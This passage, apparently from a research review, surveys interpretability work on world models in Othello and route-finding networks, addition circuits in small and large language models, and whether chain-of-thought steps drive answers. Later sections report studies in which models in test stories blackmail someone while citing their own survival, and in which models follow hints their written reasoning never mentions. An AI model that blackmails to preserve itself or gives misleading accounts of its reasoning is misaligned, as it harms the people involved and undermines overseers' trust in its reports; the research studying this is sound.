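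Vafa and colleagues therefore examine longer continuations. A network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states and a continuation is valid after only one of them, the network should allow it after that sequence and not the other.

They applied this to networks trained on routes between places in Manhattan, based on taxi journeys. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the lengths of streets, and some from random walks. Nearly all their next turns were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. These are the other results, in per cent:

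| Training routes | Current location read by a probe | Agreement after two routes to the same state | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest after random changes | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The probes suggest that all three networks track the current location. But when two routes had led to the same place and the destination was the same, the first two networks usually allowed different continuations, even though the same ones are valid in both cases. Even the network trained on random walks allowed the same continuations in only 50 per cent of such cases.

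Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. The maps included streets that ran in impossible directions and would need flyovers to cross other streets. To test whether a few mistaken directions could have spoiled an otherwise good map, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network trained on random walks made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

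The faults mattered when the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Without detours, 99 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 66 per cent when the chance of a detour was 1 per cent, and to 6 per cent when it was 10 per cent. For the network trained on random walks, 51 per cent of routes were still valid when the chance was 75 per cent.

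Othello-GPT's results also depend on which games it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues found that the version trained on random games did well on both tests of continuations and kept playing almost perfectly after they replaced some of its moves. Another version, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. But in most cases it treated two openings that led to the same board as different, and its play broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues replaced moves.

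Yet probes with an extra layer could read over 90 per cent of the squares from the championship network. Li and colleagues had also edited the network's internal board one square at a time, and editing the squares that made a predicted move legal usually had a large effect on that prediction. A network can therefore have a readable board that influences its moves and still treat the same position differently depending on which moves led to it. It may use the board together with other information, such as which opening the players chose.

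Random play may teach a network to track positions because it reaches the same position in many ways and produces situations that skilled players avoid. The amount of data could also matter, since there were 20 million random games but only about 140,000 championship games. In the taxi study, however, routes based on randomly changed street lengths gave about ten times as many examples as the shortest routes but helped little. Ordinary text is more like championship games than random legal play, so language models may learn less from text than the success on random games suggests.

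Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. They also checked whether it accepted the same further clues after two sets of statements with the same meaning, and there it scored only 0.21 out of 1. The result shows that a system can give good answers without a coherent model of the situation. It doesn't show that current models have the same fault, because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

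### Using the model for something new

A scientist who knows the laws behind some data can use them to answer new questions. To test whether networks can do the same, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained them a little more on a new task and examined how they generalised.

For Othello, the researchers gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small set of labelled games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one with no previous training scored 0.71. The transformer already trained on Othello was also worse at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. Learning Othello had not led it to use the board for the new task.

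When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, some got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They suggest that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This is limited evidence about Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT, because the networks in this study chose legal moves only about 90 per cent of the time. The extra training also tests what a network readily learns next, and a network might have an accurate board but learn the new task without using it.

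Their best-known test concerned planets. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives as

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²,

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even though the researchers had given it 1 per cent of the true values as examples.

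They also trained it on forces from 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One included the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample.

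This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but it may still have had a good model of orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately before Newton explained them by a force. The test was also hard in one respect, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its path, so the mass is hard to infer from the orbit. That cannot fully explain the failure, since the predictions were also poor for our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed.

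Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network, built to obey Newton's laws of motion, that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why an ordinary transformer fails, and emphasises inductive biases, a learner's tendencies to prefer some solutions over others.

The four kinds of test therefore measure different things, and the two versions of Othello-GPT do not do equally well on them:

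| Test | What success shows | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Activations carry information about the board | Passes | Mostly passes |
| Causal use | The moves depend on that information | Passes | Passes a less exact test |
| Coherence | The same board has the same consequences, however it arose | Passes | Fails |
| Transfer | Training makes the board useful for a new task | A similar network fails | Not tested |

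### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation for results like these. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", which split information that belongs together into separate pieces and let things that should be independent affect each other. An adder with this problem might have learned to carry separately in every column, so that correcting a mistake in the tens would leave the same mistake in the hundreds and introduce errors in the units. It might give the right answer to every sum in a test and still be hard to improve or extend.

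*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that ordinary performance largely hides such faults. Two networks may give the same outputs on all the usual inputs, yet respond differently when someone changes their internal states. Fracturing would explain why a network can find a route but not cope with a detour. It is still a hypothesis, which Kumar and colleagues base on little-known observations of networks produced by simulated evolution. Poor training data could also explain some of these failures.

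Othello-GPT fits the hypothesis only in part. Its separate pattern detectors for each square look fractured. But *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and finds structure shared by the directions for different squares. The network's representation of the board may therefore be more unified than the rules that produce it.

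### Does a bundle of rules represent the board?

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games meets Harding's three criteria: its activations carry information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and the activations can misrepresent the board. When researchers change a disc in the activations, the network predicts moves that are illegal on the real board. Even in ordinary play, the rule about A4 sometimes assigns a disc to the wrong player. Yetman also requires robust behaviour, which this version shows when testers replace its moves. The championship version does not, so the case that it represents the board is weaker.

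The local rules don't change this verdict. Both sets of criteria concern what information a state carries and how the system uses it, not how elegantly the system produced it. Someone who keeps score at cards with a jumble of mental tricks still has a representation of the score. The rules need only contribute to a common record of the board that the rest of the network uses. The editing experiments suggest that they do, because changing that record changes the network's predicted moves in the right way. A late-game shortcut that goes straight from the list of moves to a legal square would not represent the board, even if it was always right.

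*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further, claiming that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the rules as well as the board. The evidence for a model of the rules is weaker. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, and could tell illegal moves to occupied squares from illegal moves that trap no discs. But they did not test whether changing the internal states that the probes read changes the network's moves. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 per cent near the end of the game, though its top prediction is almost always legal.

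An internal state that marks a move as illegal represents something about that move, not the rule that makes it illegal. The network could follow the rule without representing it. Most of the 2026 studies strengthen the case that the network represents the board, but they leave open whether it represents the rules and whether it could use its representation of the board for anything except predicting moves.

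## Arithmetic: stored sums, shortcuts and algorithms

The ways a network might add numbers are easier to list than the ways it might track an Othello board. A network could store every sum, follow an exact procedure, or combine many rough rules. Researchers have worked out the method almost completely in some small networks and partly in language models.

### A network that stops memorising

The clearest results concern modular addition, which works like a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition can use any whole number P, called the modulus, in place of 12, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by P.

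*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits Power and colleagues with a surprising discovery about this task in 2022. In Queloz and Beckmann's account, a network seemed only to memorise its training sums until a researcher went on holiday and left it running. Afterwards, it could also solve sums it had not been trained on. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking" and have since found it in networks other than transformers.

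In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. It could not have stored those answers, so the researchers examined its weights to find out how it produced them.

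### Adding by turning

The network represents each number as an angle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock, so adding the angles handles the wraparound without an extra step.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It combines two angles x and y using these identities:

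cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

For 10 + 3, the cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.

The network then gives each possible answer a score, cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less. With 113 numbers, however, neighbouring angles are only about 3° apart, so an answer that is one too high scores 0.998, and a little noise could make it outscore the right answer.

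The network solves this problem by using five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the first circle, 35 round the second, and 41, 42 and 52 round the others. On the first circle, an answer that is one too high scores only 0.71, but an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998 because it lands 112 places past the right one, almost a full turn. On the second circle, it scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the one that is eight too high totals 1.4.

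Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple combinations of sines and cosines, and its accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them better. This is unusually strong evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm, because the researchers found the same pattern in the weights, the activations and the effects of their changes. The algorithm has states for the two numbers and their sum, but none for a carry.

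### Two methods in one network

Knowing the final algorithm allowed the researchers to look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did on the training sums without the five frequencies, which shows how much it relied on memorised answers. They also measured how well it did with only those frequencies, which shows how far the general method had developed. Lower loss means better predictions:

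| Passes through the training sums | Loss on training sums without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Suddenly right |

The jump in accuracy was therefore the end of a gradual change. The network had built most of the general method while it was still failing on unseen sums, and the jump came as it lost its memorised answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The general method needs less total weight than thousands of stored sums, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. The networks did not make the jump without weight decay or a similar pressure.

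*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation of this kind, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete and the more efficient one prevails. Experiments also confirmed the explanation's prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

Suppose that 50 + 80 = 17 was one of the training sums. The network gives 17 after both 1,400 and 14,000 passes, but by the later point it has switched from recalling a stored answer to calculating it. A test using only training sums would not reveal this difference, although it could matter under Block's psychologism. For thousands of passes in between, the network used some of each method.

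### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock. They also found networks that add perfectly by another method, which they call the Pizza.

A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 12:30, and doubling the half hour past 12 gives 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line.

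This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers. Networks make up for this by using several circles. One Pizza network was right 33 per cent of the time with a single circle and 91 per cent with three.

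A perfect Clock network and a perfect Pizza network give the same answers, but only the Pizza network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A network's design partly determines which method it learns, because the Clock has to multiply its inputs and the Pizza does not. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers mostly left unexplained.

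*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of units in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is in every set. So whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

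### Many rules in a language model

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four of them, including two Llama 3 models. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

The researchers identified the units that mattered most by patching activations from one problem into another. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units per layer in the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these units to simple rules. For example, one unit responds to "226 − 68 =" because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other units respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as being even. The model answers 158 because many units each make that answer slightly more likely.

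Switching off all the units for a rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent on average, and usually affected other problems less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many memorised rules, rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising whole sums. They also studied Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training and found that its rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced another method. But the earliest version they tested could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier change.

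The rules may be less separate than they sound. The researchers looked for kinds of rule that people could recognise, and counted a unit as following a rule if about 60 per cent of the relevant problems matched it. A unit that played a part in a more systematic method could pass this test.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such a method in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0.

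They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so they call the whole code a helix. These are the positions for 36 + 59:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

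Each row is a small modular addition. For example, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit of the sum, which is 5 for 6 + 9 = 15.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for one number with values calculated from the helix formula for a second number. At the best layer, this shifted the model towards the new answer about 86 per cent as much as inserting the second number's real activations did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model's states represent numbers and that the model uses them to add.

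The evidence for the algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock method, and identified layers in GPT-J that turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, the step that would distinguish the Clock from other methods. They also found that the helix explained other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

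The two studies partly describe the same units at different levels. A unit that responds to even numbers could be using the circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be using the position on the line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with values from formulas based on the helix, the model did about 75 per cent as well as with the original inputs. So the rules use a shared code for numbers. It is still unclear whether they combine according to a single procedure or just happen to support the same answer most of the time.

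### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at around 92. Queloz and Beckmann explain that this path relies on stored associations between sums and their answers. Another path uses only the last digits, and features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 make answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths give 95.

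*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split, in which some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and others mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

The path for last digits is a small lookup table, much like the facts a schoolchild recalls when adding in columns. The rough estimate replaces the carry, and it must be within 5 of the right answer or the combination will fail. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A child who forgot to carry would also answer 85, so you couldn't tell from this mistake which method had been used.

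When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. If so, the explanation is mimicry in this report's sense, although the sum is not. When a model writes out the columns before answering, however, the written digits can become part of the calculation.

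### One adder for sums and months

Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced many kinds of addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to the same 28 units in a single layer. To find the month eight months after June, the model converts June to 6 and adds 8 on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Later layers subtract 12 from the resulting 14 and convert the 2 to February. Feucht and colleagues had expected the model to use a twelve-month circle, which would have made the subtraction unnecessary.

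This reuse is good evidence of a general procedure, because a collection of stored facts about months would not need a circuit for ordinary sums. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, produced similar reuse deliberately. They took a small network that could add six-digit numbers, copied it into a larger one, and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. The networks that had learned Othello, by contrast, made little use of the board when they learned a new task.

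Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of different sizes could learn different algorithms, and that a model with a separate token for each digit must somehow combine the digits.

### What remains of the contrast

The units in these networks range from something like an entry in a table to something like a step in a procedure. One way to see this is to count how many of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 would activate different kinds of unit:

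| Unit responds when | Sums covered |
|---|---|
| The sum is exactly 36 + 59 | 1 |
| The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 |
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1,054 |
| The first number is even | 5,000 |

The unit for 36 + 59 can determine the answer alone, so a network made only of such units would be a lookup table. The unit for even numbers gives no information about the answer until the network combines it with information about the second number. The more sums a unit covers, the more the network has to combine it with others, and there is no obvious boundary on this scale between storing and computing.

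Whether a model retrieves or computes also depends on which part of the process we ask about. Claude retrieves the last digit of 36 + 59 but computes the whole answer by combining that digit with an estimate. A network may also have no single place where it does a task. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest, and found several sets that had little in common.

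Someone who believes in a sharp line between retrieval and computation can reply that the two may be mixed and still be distinct, just as salt and water are different substances however salty the water is. Nanda and colleagues could measure their network's change from memorised answers to a general method only because they could separate the two.

A defender can also distinguish answers that a network retrieves whole from answers that it assembles from states representing parts of the problem. Block's table would retrieve its answers, while the network that had grokked modular addition would assemble its answer whenever it solved an unseen sum. Researchers can test for assembly by intervening on partial results. People who recall that 6 and 9 make 15 still count as computing, so the distinction also meets Gilestro's demand for a test that treats humans and machines alike.

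This distinction applies to whole processes, not their parts. On its own, the path that estimates 36 + 59 as about 92 would be a table of approximate sums, like the compressor that kept only their rough sizes. But when its estimate is combined with the last digit, it is a step in finding the exact answer.

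## Written reasoning: does the meaning of the steps matter?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method for adding 36 and 59 only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the sum. Many current models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they compute the answer partly from this text. Researchers can therefore edit the text and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a model adding 36 and 48 writes "6 and 8 make 14, so write 4 and carry 1". A researcher changes 14 to 13 and 4 to 3, then lets the model continue. If it answers 83, it has used the meaning of the step. If it still answers 84, it has either ignored the step or corrected it.

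Models first learn the style of written reasoning from people's worked solutions. Developers then give them problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust the weights to make texts that end in a right answer more likely. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward in this training typically doesn't depend on the steps, so a right answer earns the same reward after nonsense as after a sound proof.

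A model's written steps may not be the process that produces its answer. The model runs through all its layers for every token, and most of that computation never appears in the text. It might arrive at an answer before writing the first step, and write the steps only because worked solutions usually contain them. One interpretation is that the steps merely look like reasoning, and improve the answers only because every extra token gives the model more computation. The other is that the model needs the content of the steps, at least on hard problems.

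### Changing the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests. Its chains of thought were short, about four sentences on average. The researchers cut them off at different points and asked for an answer, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. These are the results for four of the tests, in per cent, with the changed answers averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text:

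| Test | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Right without steps | Right with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| Examination questions in 57 subjects | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| Easy school science | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of all people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its working, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67 per cent. The written figure meets Harding's criteria for a representation in this example, because the model used it and gave a wrong answer when the figure was wrong.

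The model hardly used its steps on easy science questions, where it didn't need them. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can use the content of its steps and still use it badly.

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a third view, that the steps carry the state of a computation forward, but not necessarily through their meaning in English. A knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk without meaning "milk" to anyone else. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the steps without changing their meaning. This should have lowered accuracy if the model relied on a private code in its choice of words, but accuracy stayed about the same. However, models now get much more training that rewards only the answer, which could encourage such codes.

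Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored single steps in newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much this altered the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

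If confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first case and from 0.60 to 0.20 in the second, the score would be ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The second case is needed because a text may state the same result twice, and then changing it in only one place has no effect.

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion weights, scored 0.005 or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60 per cent. Some of these steps were checks, and a model might write a correct check but not use it in its answer. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's texts, accuracy stayed much the same, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The model therefore uses only some of the steps in a given text.

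A low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use a step, since it may spot the altered number and recalculate it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that artificial edits can understate how much a text matters. The researchers used stories in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt. Sentences they wrote or copied from other texts had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects.

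In the same stories, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until no similar sentence appeared, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Removing sentences that set out a plan changed it more. The stated motive seems to have had little influence on the decision, while the plans helped to produce it.

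### Dots in place of steps

If written steps help only because they add computation, meaningless tokens should help just as much. Lanham and colleagues replaced the steps with rows of dots and found no gain on any of their tests.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use dots. The main puzzle gives a list of groups of digits and asks whether any three groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The groups 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With twelve groups, a small transformer was right 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, close to guessing, and 100 per cent when dots came first. It learned this only because half of its training examples spelled out the sums of pairs. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots.

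This puzzle suits dots because no pair's sum depends on another's, so the network can work on different pairs at different dots simultaneously. The number of layers limits how many results can build on one another before the answer. Writing a result down avoids this limit because the model reads it back in at the first layer and can continue from there. Tracking a ball under one of several cups through hundreds of swaps, for example, involves a long chain of results because each position depends on the one before. According to the theory that Pfau and colleagues cite, transformers can solve problems of this kind with enough written steps but not with dots alone.

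Large models now benefit from dots without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve without written steps. Dots raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21 to 24 per cent and Kimi K2's from 27 to 36 per cent. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less.

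The researchers also decoded the activations at the dots. In the questions about two facts, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, their sum appeared just before the answer. When it was wrong, the activations usually still contained both numbers but not the sum. To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the dots from one system of equations into another that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35 per cent of cases, but matched the other problem's answer in only 6 per cent. This result is much less clear-cut than turning "Austin" into "Sacramento", but the other problem's answer did rise from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs.

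The activations at the meaningless dots carry content that affects the answer. So even when the benefit comes from extra computation, that computation can use representations that never appear in the text. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps instead, each intermediate value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it, so the text followed the computation closely in that case.

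### Steps from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether steps have to be relevant at all. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The steps were records of A*, a standard search procedure that explores the most promising squares first, so a program could check every one. Some models learned from correct records. Others learned from the same mazes and the same correct paths, but with each record taken from a different maze. These are the percentages of valid paths on new mazes of the kind used in training:

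| Steps in the training examples | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on the wrong records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, but they found paths at least as often as the others. On mazes with loops, even the model trained on correct records wrote a valid search before only 81 per cent of its valid paths. Training for right answers can make the steps less sound. Further training that rewarded only the answer raised this model's success rate from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of its valid paths that followed a valid search fell to 43 per cent.

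*Position* (2025) argues against calling such text "thinking" and criticises researchers who treat the text's length as a measure of effort. The maze results support this criticism. The model trained on mazes without loops tended to write longer records for harder problems on familiar mazes, but not on mazes with loops.

This is the best evidence that steps can help without meaning what they appear to mean. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct records ignores them, because the check counts a whole record as invalid if one step is illegal, and a model could still use the other steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that replacing a small share of the training records with wrong ones lowered accuracy, while replacing all of them restored it. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Another possible explanation is that models learn to rely on the records when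 most are relevant, so a few irrelevant ones lower accuracy.

### Hints that the steps leave out

A model's written steps can affect its answer and still give a misleading account of how the model reached it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model changes its answer to B, they check whether its steps mention the professor. Brauer and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20 per cent.

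*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which twelve more recent models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the steps nor the final answer mentioned the hint. Such figures depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), steps were judged to acknowledge a hint 69.7 per cent of the time under one method and 82.6 per cent under another.

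A hint can affect a model's answer at least partly through its written steps, even when those steps never mention the hint. Macar and colleagues tested this on 40 questions. They took steps that a model had written after seeing a hint it never mentioned, then gave them to the same model without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. The more of the text the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence made the difference. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals a second thought, 30 per cent less when it had the hint. Similarly, an interviewer who already prefers one candidate may notice mostly that candidate's strengths, and then sincerely cite them as the reason for the choice.

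Researchers can also insert a reason directly into a model's written steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes, for example, inserting the thought that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Such insertions affected the outputs, but the models did not report this influence.

### Easy and hard questions

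*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. The researchers tried three ways of predicting a model's final answer at successive points in its text: applying a probe to its activations, interrupting it to demand an answer, and asking another language model to judge from the text alone.

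On the recall questions, the probe and the interruption method were accurate almost from the start, well before an answer appeared in the text. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates of improvement of the probe and the reader of the text differed by 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS 120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between recall and science was weaker. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on recall questions and 30 per cent on science questions, with similar accuracy.

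Interrupting a model can also make an important step look useless. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten MATH problems that a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a replacement. They compared the answers, counting only replacements with a clearly different meaning.

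One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence would not have revealed this effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations did, probably because the plan had already determined which calculations would follow.

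The sample is small, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems whose outcome was uncertain, where individual sentences could affect the answer most. But a model would also most need written reasoning on these problems. The imitation interpretation fits best where a model can recall the answer, as with easy science and much of MMLU. The maze results also support it, because irrelevant steps helped there. Algebra, graduate science and competition problems support the view that the model needs the content, although many single steps in its text may still have no effect on the answer.

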